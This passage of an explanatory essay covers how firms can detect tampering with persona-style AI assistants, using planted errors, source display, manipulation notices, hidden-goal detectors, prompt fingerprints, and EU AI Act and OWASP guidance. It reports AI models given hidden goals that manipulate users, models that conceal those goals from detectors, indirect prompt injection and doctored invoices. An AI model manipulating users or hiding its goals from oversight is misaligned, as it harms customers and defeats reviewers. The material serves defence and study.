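Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. Someone else could have found it in that time, though there is no evidence that anyone did. McKinsey's investigation found no sign of unauthorised access to client data, but an intruder could have changed a prompt without opening any client data, so that finding does not show whether Lilli's instructions were changed.

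The bias would also distort any comparison of named and unnamed assistants based on known incidents. If a name and a job title make staff more likely to dismiss odd output as a colleague's mistake, fewer cases involving personified assistants will be discovered. Those assistants would then seem safer than plain ones because people were worse at noticing tampering.

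## Checks that do not depend on an employee becoming suspicious

The planted memories and one of the changes to Grok were discovered without anyone needing to notice a strange answer. A firm can set up similar checks and make faults easier to spot for the managers who still sign the memos. Most experiments on helping reviewers concern ordinary errors rather than manipulation.

### Planted errors in routine work

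Airports have long tested whether screeners are paying attention by using software to add the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports an item, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. A finance department could insert known errors into some of Heath Ledger's memos, record whether managers flag them, and restore the correct memo before anyone pays.

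Planted items are also meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in a simulated baggage task missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one and look at fewer objects in each image. A manager who has never seen an altered memo is in a similar position.

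Planting targets does not reliably help people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

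Planted items work better as a measurement. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also caught more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. A screener one standard deviation better than average on projected items had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real one, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85%.

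Screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a firm's planted errors may overstate how well its managers catch real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, also found that about one in six projected images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that badly aligned items had a small effect, and that without them the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

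A firm can make planted errors realistic by copying mistakes its assistant has made, such as wrong totals. But a test with only wrong totals doesn't show whether managers would catch tampering, so the firm also needs to plant memos that recommend paying an invoice the manager should hold.

### How many planted errors a firm needs

Suppose a firm wants to know whether presenting its assistant as an employee lowers recall from 37% to 30%, as it seemed to at firms with AI agents on the org chart. The firm describes the assistant as an employee for half of the planted errors and as a tool for the rest. It wants 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real, and a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of planted errors needed under each description is:

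n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 37% from one of 30% takes about 710 planted errors per group, or 1,420 in total. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags. At a similar rate of 3%, a team that reviews 1,000 memos a month would plant 30 errors a month and need almost four years to reach that total.

| Fall in recall | Planted errors per description | Time at 30 planted errors a month |
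|---|---|---|
| 37% to 30% | 710 | 47 months |
| 37% to 25% | 230 | 15 months |
| 37% to 20% | 107 | 7 months |
| 37% to 15% | 59 | 4 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every planted error as a separate test. Some managers are more careful than others, so results from the same manager tend to be alike. If k managers each review m errors under one description, the effective number of errors is:

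effective number = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two results from the same manager. The airport figures imply that ρ is about 0.02 for screeners. If ρ is the same for managers, a group of 14 could never provide the equivalent of 710 independent errors, however many errors each manager reviewed. The firm could remove most of this problem by having every manager work under both descriptions, but the managers would then notice the change.

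A small team therefore can't measure the effect of its own assistant's name unless the effect is very large, but it can still measure how well its managers check. If they catch 37 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch between 28% and 47% of errors overall, which is enough to show that a manager's signature offers limited protection. Ten planted errors can reveal a manager who isn't reading at all, since someone who catches 37% of errors would miss all ten only about 1% of the time.

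Ranking individual managers takes longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per screener gave a rough indication of who was better, if the items were hard enough. Before a result has consequences for anyone, they recommend a more reliable score, which took between 159 and 324 items. If five managers shared 30 planted errors a month, each would need nearly a year and a half to reach 100.

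### The source beside the answer

A manager is more likely to compare a memo with the invoice if both are on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of helping people check AI answers. They gave 162 people 15 answers about three science articles, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

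| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The last four rows are rough calculations from the published averages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but only because most answers were right. People who read explanations accepted nearly all of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity was almost the same as everyone else's, so the explanations seem mainly to have made them demand more evidence before rejecting an answer.

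The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had written the answers. Trust in the AI was 5.4 out of 7 when people saw the explanations, compared with 4.1 when they saw the full article and 4.3 when they saw the paragraphs. People did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the other material.

This experiment somewhat resembles tampering. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An altered assistant that defends its own memo could affect a manager in much the same way.

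The paragraphs came from a conventional search program that ranks text by matching words. A firm should likewise have its payment system fetch the invoice, because an altered assistant could choose a misleading extract. Extracts can also omit important details. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were the most accurate, though the difference between them and people with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

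Irons and colleagues excluded results from people who had hardly opened the supporting material. Their figures therefore measure how well people judge when they look at the source, but an office also has to get them to look. A payment screen that displays the invoice automatically removes one reason not to look, though a manager can still ignore the invoice.

### Training

The best available test of training people to have realistic expectations of an assistant had discouraging results. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, used the same drone simulator as the hijacking experiment, again with a person playing the "synthetic" pilot. They divided 30 teams equally between three kinds of training.

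Teams with trust-calibration training learned that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to malfunctions, and that they should be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the team to send the message again. Teams with coordination training practised with a pilot that sent and asked for information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The remaining teams had only basic training.

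Calibration training kept trust in the pilot higher after repeated failures when trust was measured with a single question, but a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. The training did not help teams overcome more of the pilot's failures than basic training did. Coordination training did help with those failures, although the researchers had expected it to help with equipment faults.

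The analysis combines three failures, two ordinary misunderstandings and a simulated hijacking, so it does not show whether either kind of training helped against tampering. Calibration training might even be harmful in cases of tampering, because people who expect glitches have an innocent explanation ready when an assistant behaves oddly. Persistence was also the wrong response to the hijacking, which teams had to report to someone outside.

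An accounts team would probably benefit more from practising that last step. Managers could rehearse holding a payment, calling the supplier on a number already on file and telling whoever can inspect the assistant. Nobody in the thirty-team experiment received this kind of training.

### Notices about manipulation

The measures described so far help people see a fault, but a manager who sees one may still take it for an ordinary error. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could point out manipulation during a conversation. In the study, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

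About half of the participants saw a notice after the AI's third reply warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

Without notices, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the AI was pushing. With notices, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This result is much more encouraging than HAT-Lab's, where people who saw interrupting alerts still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tampered tasks. However, the two studies measured different things, and the notices in this one named the tactic and the motive.

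The notices changed participants' opinions of the AI more than their behaviour. Trust in its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, while willingness to act on its advice fell less. Participants challenged the AI's motives in fewer than one in 20 messages and showed no resistance in about 40%.

The main obstacle to using such notices at work is that they always relied on inside information: the software read the tactic the AI had planned before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. They abandoned that approach. The results also do not show how people would treat an honest assistant that the software wrongly flagged, because every AI in the experiment was manipulative.

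### Finding a hidden goal in the text

Other researchers have had more success with detectors they trained for a narrower task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, collected 619,600 replies from 15 language models acting as customer-service assistants. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommends the refund every time until it gets hidden instructions to promote the voucher. It then cites the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

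The best detector given only the reply distinguished this kind of exploitation from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy. Its accuracy was 83% when it was also given the customer's message. General-purpose AI models without special training had at most 62% accuracy.

Detecting whether someone had given the assistant a goal was harder. When closed-source models were instructed to hide the goal, detectors scored 53%, where 50% is chance. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals raised this to 84%, but a firm will rarely have examples of the particular tampering it faces. Two people who tried the task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

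These detectors are even less useful when altered memos are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 79% of altered memos and 79% of good ones, and three of the month's 1,000 memos are altered. It would probably catch two of the three, but it would also flag about 209 good memos. Only about one flag in 90 would be right, and managers would soon learn to ignore the flags. The detector's accuracy may also be lower than 79%, since these detectors were trained to spot pressure on vulnerable customers, which an invoice memo doesn't contain.

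The choice of model may matter more than the detector. Fourteen of the 15 models followed hidden goals, but GPT-6.1-sol pushed them in at most 2.1% of replies. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that attribution would only require looking them up. A firm can do something similar with its own assistant by keeping a copy of the instructions it approved.

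### Changes that no reader can see

Careful reading won't reveal that a memo has been altered if it looks like a good one, so the firm has to check the assistant itself, beginning with who can change it. Very few people should be able to edit its system prompt, stored memories or list of tools, and each change should need a second person's approval.

The software has to enforce that approval, because a rule that employees can bypass mainly restrains those who would have asked anyway. xAI said that whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 had got around its existing review process.

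A change log should record who changed what and when, and the people who can edit the prompt should not be able to edit the log. The firm can also store a digital fingerprint of the approved prompt, a short code that changes if any character in the prompt changes. A separate program can then check the prompt in use against this fingerprint, perhaps every few minutes. If an outsider had rewritten Lilli's prompts through its database, a check like this could have raised an alarm without any consultant noticing a strange answer.

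Fingerprints do not catch every manipulation. An indirect prompt injection leaves the system prompt unchanged, and an insider with authority to approve changes can approve a bad one. Limiting what the assistant may do helps in both cases. If Heath Ledger cannot alter a supplier's bank details, a misleading memo about those details does less damage.

The firm can also test the assistant's behaviour with a fixed set of cases, such as past invoices for which the firm already knows the right recommendation. It reruns them after every change and compares the answers, and it should also do this on a schedule because an unauthorised change may not be recorded. A language model's answers vary a little between runs, so one different answer is a reason to look more closely rather than proof of tampering.

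These tests detect broad changes easily, but they detect narrow ones only if the questions cover them. If tampering affects three memos in 1,000, the firm would need about 1,000 randomly chosen questions for a 95% chance of including an affected case. If the tampering favours a particular supplier, choosing at least one invoice from every regular supplier is more efficient. Computers can run these questions overnight, whereas rereading 1,000 memos would double managers' work.

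I have found no experiment that measures how much tampering these controls catch in offices.

The case for these checks rests on how they work and on incidents such as Grok's. Their clear advantage over the other measures is that they work equally well whatever staff think of the assistant.

### What the law and industry guidance say

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to remain aware of automation bias. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

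An assistant that ranks job applicants would normally fall under these rules, but one that only processes invoices probably would not. Awareness is also a modest goal, since the earlier review found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Other articles are more relevant to tampering. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and Article 15 requires them to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output.

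OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, addresses personification more directly. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists "human-agent trust exploitation" as a risk. OWASP warns that people may trust an agent because it is fluent and seems expert, and that an attacker can use this trust to influence their decisions. In one scenario, which closely resembles the Heath Ledger case, a finance assistant reads a doctored invoice and recommends an urgent payment, and a manager approves it.

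OWASP's recommendations include explicit confirmation of risky actions, logs that nobody can alter and an easy way for users to report suspicious behaviour. They reflect security specialists' judgement and do not measure how much a name or a friendly manner adds to the risk.

### Dropping the persona

A firm could also rename Heath Ledger "invoice matching" and take it off the org chart. This would take little effort, and the ALEX-3 experiment found lower recall at firms with agents on the chart, which is some reason to try it. A plainer tone might help too, since people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers.

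The evidence that removing the assistant's name would restore checking is weak. The ALEX-3 result comes from one small subgroup, and the experiment compared descriptions of an unfamiliar assistant. It did not test removing the name of an assistant that staff had worked with for months, and they might keep calling it Heath and treating it as before.

Renaming an AI assistant may also leave unchanged the formal role that, for Wiles and colleagues, makes it an employee. If the assistant, now called "invoice matching", still drafts every memo and the manager only signs, the work may seem no more like the manager's own. To change that, a firm would have to change the manager's job, for instance by having the manager record the amount and supplier from the invoice before seeing the recommendation.

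Even if dropping the persona worked fully, managers would still miss about 63% of ordinary errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the share of wrong answers caught was roughly 40 percentage points higher among people who saw source paragraphs than among people who saw AI explanations. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a firm with time for only one change should probably put the invoice on the screen.

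Keeping the persona has few proven benefits, since managers were also keen to adopt AI that their leaders presented as a tool. Staff need some way to refer to a particular assistant when they report a problem, but a label such as "invoice matching" works as well as a name such as "Heath Ledger". A firm can therefore reasonably drop the persona as an easy precaution, provided that it does not count the new name as a safeguard when it decides how closely to control the system prompt.
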